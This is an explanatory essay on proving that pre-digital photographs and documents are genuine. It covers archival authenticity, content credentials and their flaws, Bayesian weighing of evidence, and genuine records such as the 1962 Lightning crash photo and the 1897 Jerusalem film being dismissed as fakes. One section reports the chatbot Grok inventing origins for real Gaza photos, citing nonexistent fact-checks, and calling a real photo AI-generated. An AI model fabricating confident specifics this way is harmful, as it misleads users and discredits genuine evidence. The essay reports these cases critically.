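# Proving that photographs and documents from before digital capture are genuine

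## What authenticity means for a record made before digital capture

Nearly every photograph, letter, film and tape that survives from the twentieth century began as a physical object. Most people now encounter them as scans, which generative AI can imitate convincingly. Camera and software makers partly address this problem for new pictures with content credentials, which are signed data about where a file came from and how it was changed. A device or program signs the credentials when someone makes or edits the file, so a negative from 1944 has none. If an archive scans that negative today and signs the scan, the credentials cover the scan but add nothing to the documentation of the negative's previous eighty years.

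The gap also extends well beyond the 1940s. Leica's M11-P, the first consumer camera to attach credentials, came out only in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A few months later, Shapiro and Mattmann (2024) pointed out in *AI is Coming for the Past, too* that once marks on new files teach people to distrust whatever lacks one, everything older becomes easier to call into question. They were writing about watermarks, which are imperceptible marks inside the file itself, but the argument applies equally to signatures.

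Archivists use *record* for a document that someone made or received in the course of a practical activity and then set aside. This is roughly the definition used by InterPARES 3, a phase of a long-running international project on preserving records. A pre-digital record is a photograph, film, sound recording or document that first existed in physical form, even if people scanned it later. The *original* is that first physical object, such as the negative or the signed sheet. A print that a newspaper darkroom made from the negative the same week is an early print, not the original, though it may be very valuable. A *scan* is any digital copy, including a phone snapshot of a print. *Provenance* means where a record came from, who made it and who has held it.

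Different trades use the word *authenticity* for different things. In *Providing Grounds for Trust II*, MacNeil gives the archivist's definition: an authentic record is provably what it claims to be and free of falsification or improper change. MacNeil divides this into identity (the attributes that distinguish the record from all others) and integrity (the record is complete and uncorrupted in its essentials). The *Content Credentials* specification, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), defines authenticity as a set of facts about digital content that software can check for tampering. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of the C2PA system, uses the word for matters such as whether the content truthfully represents real events. A scan of a wartime propaganda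 photograph that isn't digitally signed could be authentic in MacNeil's sense but not in the other two. The archival sense suits old records best because it applies to objects without digital signatures and treats the truth of the picture as a separate matter.

### Hashes, signatures and credentials

A hash is a short value that a program computes from the bytes of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. So if a library published the hash of a scan in 2015, anyone with a copy can compute the hash of that copy and check whether it is identical to the 2015 file. Because the hash depends on the file's bytes rather than on how the picture looks, a second scan of the same negative, or the first scan saved at lower quality, will have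 a completely different hash. A mismatch may therefore mean only that someone resized the image.

A digital signature ties a hash to a signer. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software hashes the message and uses the secret key to turn that hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the message has not changed since signing and that whoever signed it had the secret key. A certificate signed by a recognised authority connects the public key to a name. MacNeil's research group compared the digital signature to a medieval sovereign's seal. Like a seal, a signature is only as reliable as the control over what it is applied to. Golaszewski and colleagues describe how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking tool still reported the signature as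 valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

A content credential packages hashes and signatures together with statements about the file. In C2PA's example, a camera takes a picture and writes statements, called assertions, that contain information about the camera, a thumbnail, and hashes that bind the photograph to the rest of the package. It lists the assertions in a "claim", signs the claim, and embeds everything in the JPEG. To check the file, a program verifies the signature and the certificate behind it, then recomputes the hash over the file's bytes. If the result differs from the stored value, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) instructs the program to reject the credential. However, the hash may omit certain byte ranges. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location data in an omitted range, so Golaszewski and colleagues could change a photograph's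 recorded location, and a checking tool displayed the false location without reporting a problem. They advise against relying on the system yet for journalism or legal evidence.

These bugs are fixable, and the January 2026 version of the specification took up some of their suggestions. The more serious limit for old records cannot be fixed. According to C2PA (2025), credentials show only whether provenance data is well formed, free of tampering and signed by someone on a trusted list, not whether it is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that nothing in the system prevents a legitimate signer from signing a misleading statement. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, which for the 1944 negative means everything before it was scanned. IPTC, the news industry's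 standards body, has a standard label for such files, "Digitised from a transparent negative". That label would also be accurate for an AI image that someone photographed onto film last week and then scanned.

### Three questions that disputes run together

When someone says that an old photograph is fake, they may be denying any of three things, often without noticing which:

1. Is the physical object as old as people claim?
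2. Does the copy in circulation match that object?
3. Does the record show what its caption says?

Different questions about a record's authenticity can have different answers, and each needs its own evidence. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *authenticity* quotes Clifford Lynch, a specialist in digital libraries, who says that tests of authenticity can check specific claims ("did X author this document?") but can't answer open-ended questions ("who wrote it?"). The entry also says that an authentic record need not have reliable content. It therefore helps to write down the claim before examining the record.

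Stalin's regime altered photographs to remove purged comrades, one of the older cases Shapiro and Mattmann recall. A print retouched in the 1930s would pass any test of its age because it really is from the 1930s. Comparing it with the negative or an earlier print, if either survives, can reveal the alteration. An AI-generated "scan" of a photograph that never existed fails a more basic test, because there is no physical photograph to examine. But a person who has only the file cannot tell that the physical photograph doesn't exist, and will usually argue about the pixels instead.

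The Zinoviev letter is a harder case. The *Daily Mail* published it four days before the British general election of 1924 as a secret message from the head of the Communist International in Moscow. Its origin remains unproved, though an official investigation in the 1990s concluded that anti-communist Russian émigrés had most likely produced it. Testing the paper and ink would be of little help, since a forger working in 1924 would have used materials from the time. Who wrote the letter is part of its identity, in MacNeil's sense, and therefore part of its authenticity. Captions on photographs also mix claims about the making of the record, such as "Taken by the army photographer at the bridge on 6 June", with claims about the world, such as "enemy troops fleeing", which the photographer may have got wrong or made up.

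Photographers have also arranged scenes since the early years of the medium. In July 1863 Alexander Gardner's team photographed a dead Confederate soldier behind a stone wall at Gettysburg, and Gardner published the picture as the home of a rebel sharpshooter. Historians later found the same body about forty yards away in other plates from the same visit. The photographers had evidently carried it to a better setting, and the man was probably an ordinary infantryman. The picture is still an authentic photograph, despite its false caption, because the plate dates from 1863, the published prints derive from it, and nobody doubts that Gardner's team made it.

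Not everyone would call Gardner's plate authentic. The terminology database of InterPARES Trust, a later phase of the same archival project, lists a stricter sense from photography, which requires that nobody tampered with the scene. That standard is reasonable for a news desk choosing pictures, but it confuses a dispute about forgery because it groups Gardner's plate with computer-generated images. The database's *trustworthiness* entry follows archival theory in treating accuracy, reliability and authenticity as distinct components, so a record can be authentic without being accurate. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for libraries, archives and museums, likewise leave the truth of a record's content to researchers and subject experts.

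A photograph can be genuine even if its wartime caption names the wrong village, so an error in the caption does not prove that the photograph is fake. An archive that produces the negative has answered the first question and perhaps the second, but it still has to argue that the caption names the right village.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence about an old record is almost never conclusive, so it helps to have a way of saying how far each piece should move a reasonable person. The standard tool is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

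posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the record is genuine before one looks at the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the record is genuine than if it is fake. Written out for a piece of evidence E:

P(genuine | E) / P(fake | E) = [P(genuine) / P(fake)] × [P(E | genuine) / P(E | fake)]

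A likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that the record is genuine by ten. A ratio below 1 lowers those odds, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. Knowing that a genuine 1944 print would have a white border is useful only if one also knows how often a fake would have one.

Let E be "it looks real to a careful viewer", and suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 out of 100 genuine photographs pass this test and only 5 out of 100 fakes do. The likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, so passing is strong evidence that a photograph is genuine. If fakes improve until 95 out of 100 of them pass too, the ratio falls to 95/95, or 1, and passing is no longer evidence, even though genuine photographs look the same as before. Five out of 100 genuine photographs and 5 out of 100 fakes now fail the test, so "it looks like AI to me" also has a ratio of 1. Dismissing a picture by eye is then no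 more justified than accepting it by eye.

Whether the ratio has fallen to 1 depends on the picture and on who is looking. Golaszewski and colleagues write that fabricated images now strain both human judgement and existing forensic tools, which is weaker than saying that both have failed. But even a ratio of 1.5 or 2 would hardly settle a contested case. Cheap forgery can also lower the prior odds, the other term in the formula. Shapiro and Mattmann stress how far the cost of near-perfect fakes has dropped, and if more fakes are in circulation, a picture of unknown origin starts with worse odds of being genuine.

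The formula also covers missing credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a credential evidence when present and "silent" when absent, partly because screenshots and most uploads strip credentials out. There could be exceptions. If a news agency signed every picture and delivered the files directly, an unsigned one from last week would be suspicious. But "silent" is accurate for a scan of a 1944 negative, because most genuine scans and most fakes have no credential, so the ratio is close to 1. When a credential is present, its worth depends on the signer. Murray and Sternfeld see credentials as useful to archives because they can carry a verifiable statement that a trusted repository released the file. That statement can change the odds that the negative is genuine only as far as the repository's knowledge of the negative justifies.

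It is tempting to collect several pieces of evidence and multiply all their ratios. This is legitimate only when the pieces are independent, both on the assumption that the record is genuine and on the assumption that it is fake. The general rule for two pieces, A and B, is:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B, given A

If B merely repeats A, the second factor is 1. Three newspapers that ran a picture from the same agency print count as one piece of evidence about what was on the negative, because any retouching of the print would appear in all three. A forger can also make two pieces of evidence dependent, which is easier to miss. Someone who finds 1940s paper for a false letter has probably found a 1940s typewriter too. If the paper and the typeface each have a ratio of 10 when taken alone, their combined ratio may be only 12 or 15. Multiplying them to get 100 would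 wrongly treat them as independent.

Now that appearance proves little, authenticating a record depends on evidence beyond how convincing it looks. Documented custody can show that the record was in a particular box in a particular building before image generators existed. Physical examination of the original tests whether its paper, ink or emulsion fits the claimed date. Where only a copy survives, image analysis can look for traces of editing or generation that the eye misses. Independent evidence, such as a unit diary or a second photographer's negatives from the same afternoon, may agree with details in the picture that a forger had no way of knowing. If an archive registered a hash of its scan years ago, anyone can check whether a scan in circulation is the same file. Courts have rules about how much of this evidence a party must produce before an old record can go in front of a jury.

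## Genuine records dismissed as fakes

On 13 September 1962, test pilot George Aird was landing an English Electric Lightning fighter at Hatfield, north of London. A fire in the rear of the jet had weakened the tailplane controls. At about 100 feet the nose pitched up and Aird ejected. He fell through a greenhouse roof and broke both legs. Jim Meads, a professional photographer who lived near the airfield, had walked out to watch. His photograph shows the jet falling nose first just above the field, the pilot in the air beside it, and a young man on a tractor in the foreground who has turned to look.

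The picture seems to have been doubted almost at once. Mick Sutterby, the man on the tractor, recalled in a 2011 email that Meads took it to the *Daily Mail*, "who said it was a fake", before the *Daily Mirror* published it. Fear of Landing's *The Story Behind an Unbelievable Photograph* reproduces the email. Sutterby was writing from memory nearly fifty years later, was not involved in the dealings with the newspapers, and got at least one detail wrong. He thought officials had held the picture back for about three months, but the *Mirror* ran it on 9 October, less than four weeks after the crash.

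Accounts also differ on what ended the first round of doubt. According to RedShark News' *How AI is ruining real photography. And yes, this image is real*, people became convinced the picture was real after the government tried and failed to stop its publication with a D-Notice, an official request to editors to withhold something on security grounds. In Fear of Landing's account, the photographs went first to the Ministry of Aviation, and Meads sold them to the *Mirror* after the ministry released them. Neither site reproduces an official document, but in both accounts officials treated the picture as a real image of a sensitive aircraft. They would have had little reason to do so if they thought it was a hoax.

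Social media users raised the second round of doubt in the AI period. RedShark News describes a post of the photograph where a high proportion of the comments questioned it. Some asked how Meads could have got everything in focus, and others how he "just happened" to be in the right place. The commenters are anonymous and nobody counted them. Some kept doubting even when shown direct evidence, and the article mentions no one who changed their mind.

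Meads's luck has a good explanation. He lived next door to another test pilot, Bob Sowray, who had told him that he, Sowray, would be flying the Lightning that day (Aird took his place at the last minute). Meads had also trained as a photographer at de Havilland, the company that ran the airfield, according to his Horse & Hound obituary, *'His monochrome photographs grace the houses of many'*. Even without the neighbour, the objection that the photograph is too lucky to be genuine would be weak. Plenty of people photographed aircraft in 1962, but almost none of them caught an ejection and nobody reprints the other pictures, so a photograph that is still famous sixty years later will usually look absurdly lucky. A forger would also choose a dramatic moment, so the drama is about as likely in a fake as in a genuine photograph (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

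The evidence needed depends on what the doubter suspects. For someone who suspects AI, a copy of the *Mirror* from October 1962 is enough, because no image generator existed then. The newspaper is less useful to someone who suspects a darkroom composite, as the *Mail* presumably did. That person needs evidence of the crash itself, such as the accident record for the aircraft (serial number XG332), Sutterby's testimony, and an aerial photograph showing the wreck on the airfield and a hole in the greenhouse roof.

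A determined sceptic could still find inconsistencies. In an account that Foxhunting Life published, Meads wrote that he took the camera along "for some inexplicable reason", but according to Fear of Landing he planned to photograph his children with the jet behind them. People who were present at real events often disagree about such details. One Fear of Landing reader had seen a reversed copy of the picture, and another pointed out that the tractor's number plate shows which way round it should be.

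### An 1897 film that looked too new

In August 2025 a colour clip of people walking past Jerusalem's Jaffa Gate, dated 1897, spread on X. Some users wondered whether AI had made it, and others said there were no videos in 1897, although the Lumière brothers had developed their combined camera and projector in 1895. *Footage of Jerusalem from 1897 sparks debate* (2025), a fact check by the German international broadcaster DW, used a reverse image search to trace the clip to a short film that Alexandre Promio shot for the Lumières. A catalogue of Lumière films includes the same scene. Michael Allan, a University of Oregon scholar of the period's cinema, confirmed the identification, and Promio's memoirs describe a visit to Jerusalem that fits a date of April 1897.

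However, the users who suspected AI were partly right, because the copy in circulation had been altered. Promio's film is silent and black and white. Someone had coloured it, added sound, possibly with AI, and evened out the movement of the people on screen. The users' mistake was to conclude that the copy wasn't based on a genuine film. DW doesn't say whether any of them changed their minds. Its journalists did not examine the film itself, and the French culture ministry had not confirmed that the film was in its official collection. The catalogue and the memoirs are still enough to show that AI did not invent the scene.

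The same thing happens to still photographs. In August 2026 an X account posted a colour picture of English schoolchildren praying before their morning milk in 1944. Thompson (2026), in *Real 1944 Photo Is AI-Enhanced, Colorized*, found the black-and-white original in the archives of the Imperial War Museums. The version on X had sharper features on some of the children's faces and a different style of cup. This was not a dismissal, but it could lead to one. People usually restore old pictures with AI with good intentions, but doing so gives genuine records the traces that others look for in fakes. Software could correctly flag the colour version as AI-altered, and a user could then wrongly tell others that the scene never took place.

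Meads's photograph and Promio's film are among the few specific records from before digital capture that people are known to have doubted in the AI period. Most of the other well-documented dismissals from 2025 and 2026 involve recent digital pictures.

### Chatbots as a source of doubt

In summer 2025 newspapers around the world printed a photograph by Abdel Kareem Hana of a girl in Gaza pleading for food. When X users asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, where the picture came from, it said the picture was taken on 10 August 2014 near Mount Sinjar in Iraq and showed a Yazidi girl fleeing Islamic State. All of this was wrong. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, confirmed for the Australian news agency AAP that the picture was from Gaza in 2025. By then, DW reported in a separate fact check, many users had repeated Grok's answer and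 called the photograph a lie. Grok's answer contradicted the caption, the third of the three questions that people confuse in these disputes, and did not call the picture AI-generated, but people concluded that the whole thing was a deception.

Grok made the same kind of mistake with an AFP photograph of a starving child in Gaza. Omar al-Qattaa took it in July 2025, but Grok placed it in Yemen in 2016, according to a report by the French news agency carried by Al-Monitor (2025). A researcher, Diesbach, told AFP that finding the origin of an image is not a chatbot's proper role because a chatbot's aim is not accuracy. A precise date and a named mountain look like the results of research even when the model has only generated a plausible answer.

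Politicians have repeated such answers too. In October 2025 Grok's answers to users dated aerial footage on the US news channel MSNBC to 2017 and cited fact-checks that did not exist, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*. The note that Grok referred to was a user's proposal that had not passed any verification. Senator Ted Cruz accused the channel of lying in a post that he later deleted, but he had not issued a correction when the article appeared. He is the only prominent doubter in any of these cases whose later behaviour is on record, and deleting the post does not necessarily mean that he changed his mind.

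In at least one clear case, a chatbot called a genuine picture AI-generated. *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes how Grok repeatedly gave that answer about a real photograph of a fire in Glasgow. Full Fact matched the scene to a street near Glasgow Central Station and compared its details with other images of the fire. Grok later produced an apology and a correction for its separate claim that a video of the fire showed Tel Aviv.

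All of these are digital news pictures. There seems to be no well-documented case yet of a chatbot calling a genuine pre-digital photograph AI-generated. It has probably happened, given how many people now show old pictures to chatbots, but this is a guess. The nearest thing to a systematic test is a 2025 experiment by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, described in CJR's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*. The researchers gave seven chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists from major agencies and asked whether each was real, and where, when and by whom it was taken. None could consistently identify where the pictures came from, although a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

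Chatbots also mistake fake pictures for real ones. Full Fact began routine tests of major chatbots in February 2026 and logged 39 major errors in five months. In one test, several models classified an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. Because chatbots can make both kinds of error, the likelihood ratio of a chatbot's verdict on an old photograph is unknown and may be close to 1. Researchers have measured error rates for dedicated detection software. An unpublished print from a local archive is probably harder for a chatbot to judge than a front-page photograph, since there may be no captioned copy online.

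### The liar's dividend

Nobody gains much by denying that a Lightning crashed at Hatfield, but people can gain from denying a record that embarrasses them. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this problem the *liar's dividend* in work published in 2019. It is the benefit a person gets from calling genuine evidence fake when people know that convincing fakes exist. The person needn't make a fake or prove that anyone else did.

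People with a motive to deny old records did so before AI. Holocaust deniers attacked Anne Frank's diary for decades, and in 2019 the then Prince Andrew questioned the 2001 photograph of him with Virginia Giuffre. Chesney and Citron argue that deepfakes make such denials more believable. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

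Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but 3,467 watched a video. In four of the five studies, the researchers then showed some participants one of two invented replies from the politician and showed the rest no reply. In one reply, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, which the researchers call "informational uncertainty". In the other, the politician blamed opponents ("oppositional rallying"). Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

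Two of the studies compared video clips with their transcripts, so that the words were the same. The table gives the change in support compared with no reply, in standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues note that political psychologists regard 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Reply | Text, Feb 2021 | Video, Feb 2021 | Text, Nov 2022 | Video, Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | +0.19 | no clear effect | +0.24 | no clear effect |
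| Opponents are behind it | +0.15 | no clear effect | +0.21 | +0.14 |

In the first study, about 44 per cent of those who read the story and saw no reply said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw either false claim, the figure fell to between 32 and 34 per cent. In a further study, politicians won more support by calling the story misinformation than by apologising, and at least as much as by simply denying it. Another experiment by the same researchers found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

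The researchers had expected a smaller dividend for video because they thought people would consider it harder to fake. They also point out that the comparison was flawed, because the politician claimed in the video condition that someone had made a deepfake but in the text condition only denied the story, which is easier to believe. The one clear effect against video appeared in the later study. By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had dropped from 22 to 8 per cent, but that study also took place just after an election and recruited people through a different survey company.

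These results may not fully apply to old records. The participants answered before convincing video generators were in public use, so the weak effect against video is the finding most likely to be out of date. A transcript of a politician's remarks is not much like a signed letter from 1938, and none of the studies used a still photograph. The denials also didn't consistently lower belief in the scandal, even where they raised support for the politician. Some participants may have wanted a reason to stay loyal. If that is how the dividend works, producing the original negative may persuade the undecided but not committed supporters.

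A later case from Sudan suggests that calling a genuine record fake can also fail badly. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that opponents had used AI to make a leaked recording in which he and others discussed the 2018 revolution in embarrassing terms. The recording was genuine. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement on X. About 91 per cent expressed disbelief in the statement, and only two expressed agreement that AI was involved. By comparison, ten of 106 comments on a real deepfake of Sudan's army chief expressed trust in the post. Ardol's recording was recent digital audio, and the evidence comes from comments rather than an experiment. People who reply to a politician's post are not a representative sample of the public, and many of these commenters already disliked Ardol.

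The most common theme in the comments was that AI could not have made the recording. One commenter thought the overlapping voices and a satellite navigation device in the background were beyond the AI of the time. Others mentioned inside jokes and local slang. The technical argument was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker as voice cloning improves. The jokes and slang are better evidence because a forger would have had to know a lot about the speakers to include them, although some forgers do.

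### How invented history feeds the doubt

Sceptics have reason to be wary, since so many of the "historical" pictures now in circulation are inventions. *Fake AI history photos cloud the past*, an October 2024 AFP report carried by The Star, describes widely shared AI-generated images made to look like old photographs. They include black-and-white shots of a starving mother in the Great Depression and an exhausted soldier in Vietnam, and a sepia picture of a blond pair presented as the Wright brothers. The report quotes Jo Hedwig Teeuwisse, a Dutch historian who debunks such images and had noticed people making AI versions of real old photographs, sometimes very famous ones. Someone who has seen both versions and learned that one is fake may well remember only that something was wrong with "that photo".

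Such pictures are also very easy to make. *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* (Wise, 2025) describes a test for AAP in which free image generators produced a realistic image of Hitler and Churchill embracing within seconds. Other fakes reuse details from genuine records. *FAKE Photo Labeled With Recycled Caption 'Bengali Woman Carrying A British Merchant'* (Thompson, 2026) describes an image dated 1903 that reused an older caption. An invisible watermark showed that the image came from OpenAI's tools. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* (Summers, 2026) reports that Facebook pages posted invented portraits under the names of real survivors. If a relative later posts a genuine portrait of one of these survivors, it may not match the face people have already seen.

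The most detailed count of this material comes from the memorial at the former Neuengamme concentration camp near Hamburg. For Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history"), the memorial collected 100 AI-made Facebook posts about Nazi camps from June to August 2026. Fifty-six had no AI label from either the platform or the account. Sixty-one were in black and white and seven in sepia, and some had artificial grain and frayed edges. The posts received a median of 115 likes and none went viral. The report attributes the problem to the volume of posts rather than the reach of any one. The memorial did not select the posts at random, so the percentages describe only this collection, not Facebook as a whole.

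With this much invented material about, some extra caution over unsourced old pictures is sensible, but the rules of thumb people use to spot fakes can also lead them to reject genuine photographs. Writing for AAP in *History being rewritten with AI images of The Beatles, Auschwitz liberation*, Williams (2025) explains that a supposed 1939 picture of Prince Philip and Princess Elizabeth is too perfect in its framing and lighting and too clear in its details, and that an image of Anne Frank at her desk is too clear for a photograph more than 80 years old. Both are fakes, but large-format cameras of the 1930s could record extremely fine detail, and a good photographer could frame and light a picture very well. The commenters said more or less the same thing about Meads's photograph, that it was too sharp to be old.

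Another common piece of advice is to ask whether anyone could have recorded the scene at all. In DW's *Spotting AI-generated 'historical' images* (2026), the historian Sebastian Kubon suggests asking whether video existed at the time. This rules out a clip from ancient Pompeii. But X users applied the same test to Promio's film and wrongly concluded it was fake because they didn't know when cinema began. The test depends on knowledge of the period, which the viewers who most need it tend to lack.

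Both articles also compare suspect images with pictures that archives and agencies hold, which is a much better method. Williams checked the fakes against genuine photographs of Prince Philip, Anne Frank and the Beatles, and DW traced a "film" of the flag-raising on Iwo Jima to the famous 1945 photograph. This method depends on people continuing to trust the archive. DW considers the fakes most dangerous where authentic footage exists, because AI images may crowd out the real documentation.

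### How common dismissals are

Two groups of institutions gave different accounts in early 2026 of whether people doubt genuine historical records. On 13 January the German concentration camp memorials, joined by archives and museums, published an open letter to the social media platforms, Gedenkstätten Hamburg's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). They wrote that AI-made content is changing how users look at images and that users "increasingly question even authentic historical documents". In February Murray and Sternfeld, writing for a group of practitioners led by the Library of Congress, described the loss of public trust in news and social media but added that this scepticism "has not yet encroached upon heritage repositories".

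Both statements may be true. Murray and Sternfeld discuss trust in libraries, archives and museums, while the memorials describe people who see pictures on Facebook, often with no institution named. Someone who trusts the Imperial War Museums can still mistake one of its photographs for an AI image when it appears in a feed, coloured and uncredited. Nobody in the Meads or Jerusalem cases seems to have accused an archive of anything. Organised denial of the memorials' subject also began long before AI, so they would probably notice the problem before a university library did.

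Neither statement is based on published figures. The open letter includes no example of a genuine photograph being rejected, and its signatories wanted the platforms to act, which gave them a reason to state the harm strongly. Murray and Sternfeld were also calling for action, so their admission that the damage had not yet reached repositories deserves some weight because it weakens their own case. But an archive would have trouble detecting this kind of damage, because someone who decides that a photograph is AI and scrolls on does not write to the archive about it.

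The other evidence from the memorials is mostly fear about the future. Uwe Neumärker, who directs the Memorial to the Murdered Jews of Europe in Berlin, warned in Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook* that people might become unable to tell genuine documents from AI fakes. CBS News reported that Wagner, another critic of the fakes, had seen the effects of denial and trivialisation in the attitudes of some younger visitors to the camps, particularly those from parts of rural eastern Germany where far-right thinking dominates. Those attitudes have causes other than AI, and nobody has separated the effect of AI from the effects of those causes.

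Nobody appears to keep a register of genuine records that people have wrongly dismissed as fakes. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry called *AI-Generated Fake Historical Photos Spread Misinformation Online* (2024), but it records the fakes themselves. Fact-checkers take up a dismissal after the picture has gone viral, which leaves out most local and family photographs. Readers already doubted Meads in 1962, so any count would need a baseline from before image generators to show that wrongful dismissals have become more common.

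Such a count would not be hard to start. The Neuengamme project saved all the comments under its 100 posts and found that users had pointed out the use of AI under about one in five of the posts. Repeating this with 100 genuine archive photographs, half of them posted with the archive's name, would give a first estimate of how often people wrongly say that AI was used, and of whether naming the archive makes this mistake less common.

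## How archives document custody, and where custody fails

If an archive can show that it held a negative in 1987, nobody can have made it with an AI image generator. This is the simplest reason to treat custody as evidence, and it doesn't require examining the picture. The reasoning is much older than AI, and some of it goes back to disputes over medieval charters.

The best-known argument for trusting archival documents comes from Hilary Jenkinson, an archivist at the Public Record Office in London, who published a manual in 1922 that archivists still argue about. Jenkinson defined archives as documents that people drew up or used in the course of business, and that they or their legitimate successors then kept for their own reference. A clerk who lists coal deliveries in 1944 is trying to keep track of coal and can't know what historians or lawyers will be arguing about eighty years later,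 so the clerk has no reason to slant the list for them. The office also needs accurate files and keeps outsiders away from them. Jenkinson concluded that such papers are "free from the suspicion of having been tampered with in those interests", a phrase that Murray and Sternfeld quote from the 1937 edition.

The argument supports a record's authenticity better than its truth. The clerk may not be thinking of readers in 2026, but he may still falsify the record to hide that he is stealing coal. At S-21, the Khmer Rouge's main security prison in Phnom Penh, staff tortured prisoners, typed up their confessions and filed them. Those confessions are business records by Jenkinson's definition, but they are full of invented conspiracies. The argument also assumes that the papers never left the hands of the people who made them, and many photographs in local archives came from people's attics.

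A French ministry circular of 1841 set out the principle of *respect des fonds*, under which archivists keep together everything that one body, family or person created (the *fonds*) and do not mix it with records from elsewhere. The principle is usually taken to include keeping the creator's own order where it survives. This makes it harder to search by subject, since pictures of bridges, for example, may be spread across six photographers' collections. But each record stays next to the records that its maker put beside it, which can help show whether it belongs there.

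Diplomatics is the study of a document's form and of the procedure that produced it. The Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon founded it in 1681, after a Jesuit scholar cast doubt on the old charters of Benedictine monasteries. Mabillon compared many charters to work out what script, seal, opening formula and date format a particular office used at a particular time, and who signed its documents. A charter that departs from the practice of its supposed time and place needs an explanation.

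In a series of articles beginning in 1989, Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, argued that the same method works on modern office records. She distinguishes three senses of "authentic". A document is legally authentic if a public authority has guaranteed it, diplomatically authentic if it follows the practice of its time and place and is signed by someone competent to issue it, and historically authentic if what it reports is true. A passport issued by the proper office but listing a false birthplace is legally and diplomatically authentic, but not historically authentic.

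Duranti also led the InterPARES project, which extended this thinking to electronic records. Its researchers listed conditions under which an archivist may presume that a record is authentic. For example, the office that kept it should have attached a name, a date and a subject to each record, controlled who could change or delete records, and guarded against loss and corruption. The more of these conditions the office met, the stronger the presumption. When the presumption is weak, the archivist has to verify the record by other means, such as comparing it with copies held elsewhere or with the office's register of incoming and outgoing mail. In a separate list, the researchers said that archives making copies should record when they made each copy, who was responsible, how the copy relates to the original and what the copying changed.

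### One box from donor to reader

In an invented case, a press photographer's daughter offers a county record office a cardboard box in 1987. It contains 412 negatives from 1944 in paper sleeves, 38 contact sheets (prints made by laying strips of negatives directly on photographic paper) and a notebook of captions.

The daughter signs a deed of gift, which transfers ownership. The deed lets an archivist testify that a named woman gave the box on a certain day and said that her father took the pictures, but not that he took them. The archive has only her account of what happened to the box between 1944 and 1987. A good archivist therefore asks her at once where it was kept, who else had it and whether anyone took anything out, because by 2026 there may be nobody left to ask.

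The same day, the archivist enters the box in the accession register, a running list of everything the office receives. The box gets the next number, 1987/42, and the entry records the date, the donor and a short description. In a bound register the entries follow the order of arrival, so anyone who wanted to add a 1987 entry later would have to squeeze it between existing ones. How much the entry proves depends on the description. If it lists "412 negatives, 38 contact sheets, one notebook", an archivist can say that a 413th negative arrived some other way, which wouldn't be possible if it recorded only "one box of photographs".

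Next, someone numbers the negatives by pencilling 1987/42/1 to 1987/42/412 on their sleeves. From that day the archivist can testify about single negatives, if each one is described well enough to be recognised. Small archives have backlogs and may not number a collection for ten years. Until they do, the paperwork documents custody of the box but not of any particular picture in it.

The finding aid, the guide that readers use, explains who the photographer was, how the collection is arranged and what the archivist moved. It may also list the items, with entries such as "214, bridge with troops, 6 June". If the record office printed the finding aid in 1991 and sent copies to other libraries, a forger who wanted to add an item would have to alter or replace those copies too, and nobody at the record office can reach them.

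An archive box spends most of its life on a shelf. A location list and a log of movements show where it was, and a key register shows who could get at it. A reader who requests the box shows identification, fills in a slip and opens it at a supervised desk. Careful archives count the items out and back in. An archivist can then testify to who had the box and when, but is less able to testify to what the reader did with it, because reading room staff mostly watch for theft and damage.

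In 2015 the office scans the negatives. The scanning log links each file to its physical negative by listing the item number, file name, date, operator, equipment, settings, and any processing, such as turning the negative image into a positive or removing dust. Murray and Sternfeld point out that a scan needs much more documentation than a sale or loan, because the archive has to record all the technology involved. Many institutions record what happens to a file over time using PREMIS, a standard that came out of a 2003 to 2005 working group.

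On the day of scanning, the operator also computes a hash of each file, and software recomputes it at intervals. These fixity checks allow the archivist to testify that the file is bit for bit the one the operator saved, but they can't detect that the operator scanned the wrong negative. If the only list of hashes is in the archive's own database, somebody who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too, which is one reason to keep cryptographic logs of custody outside the institution.

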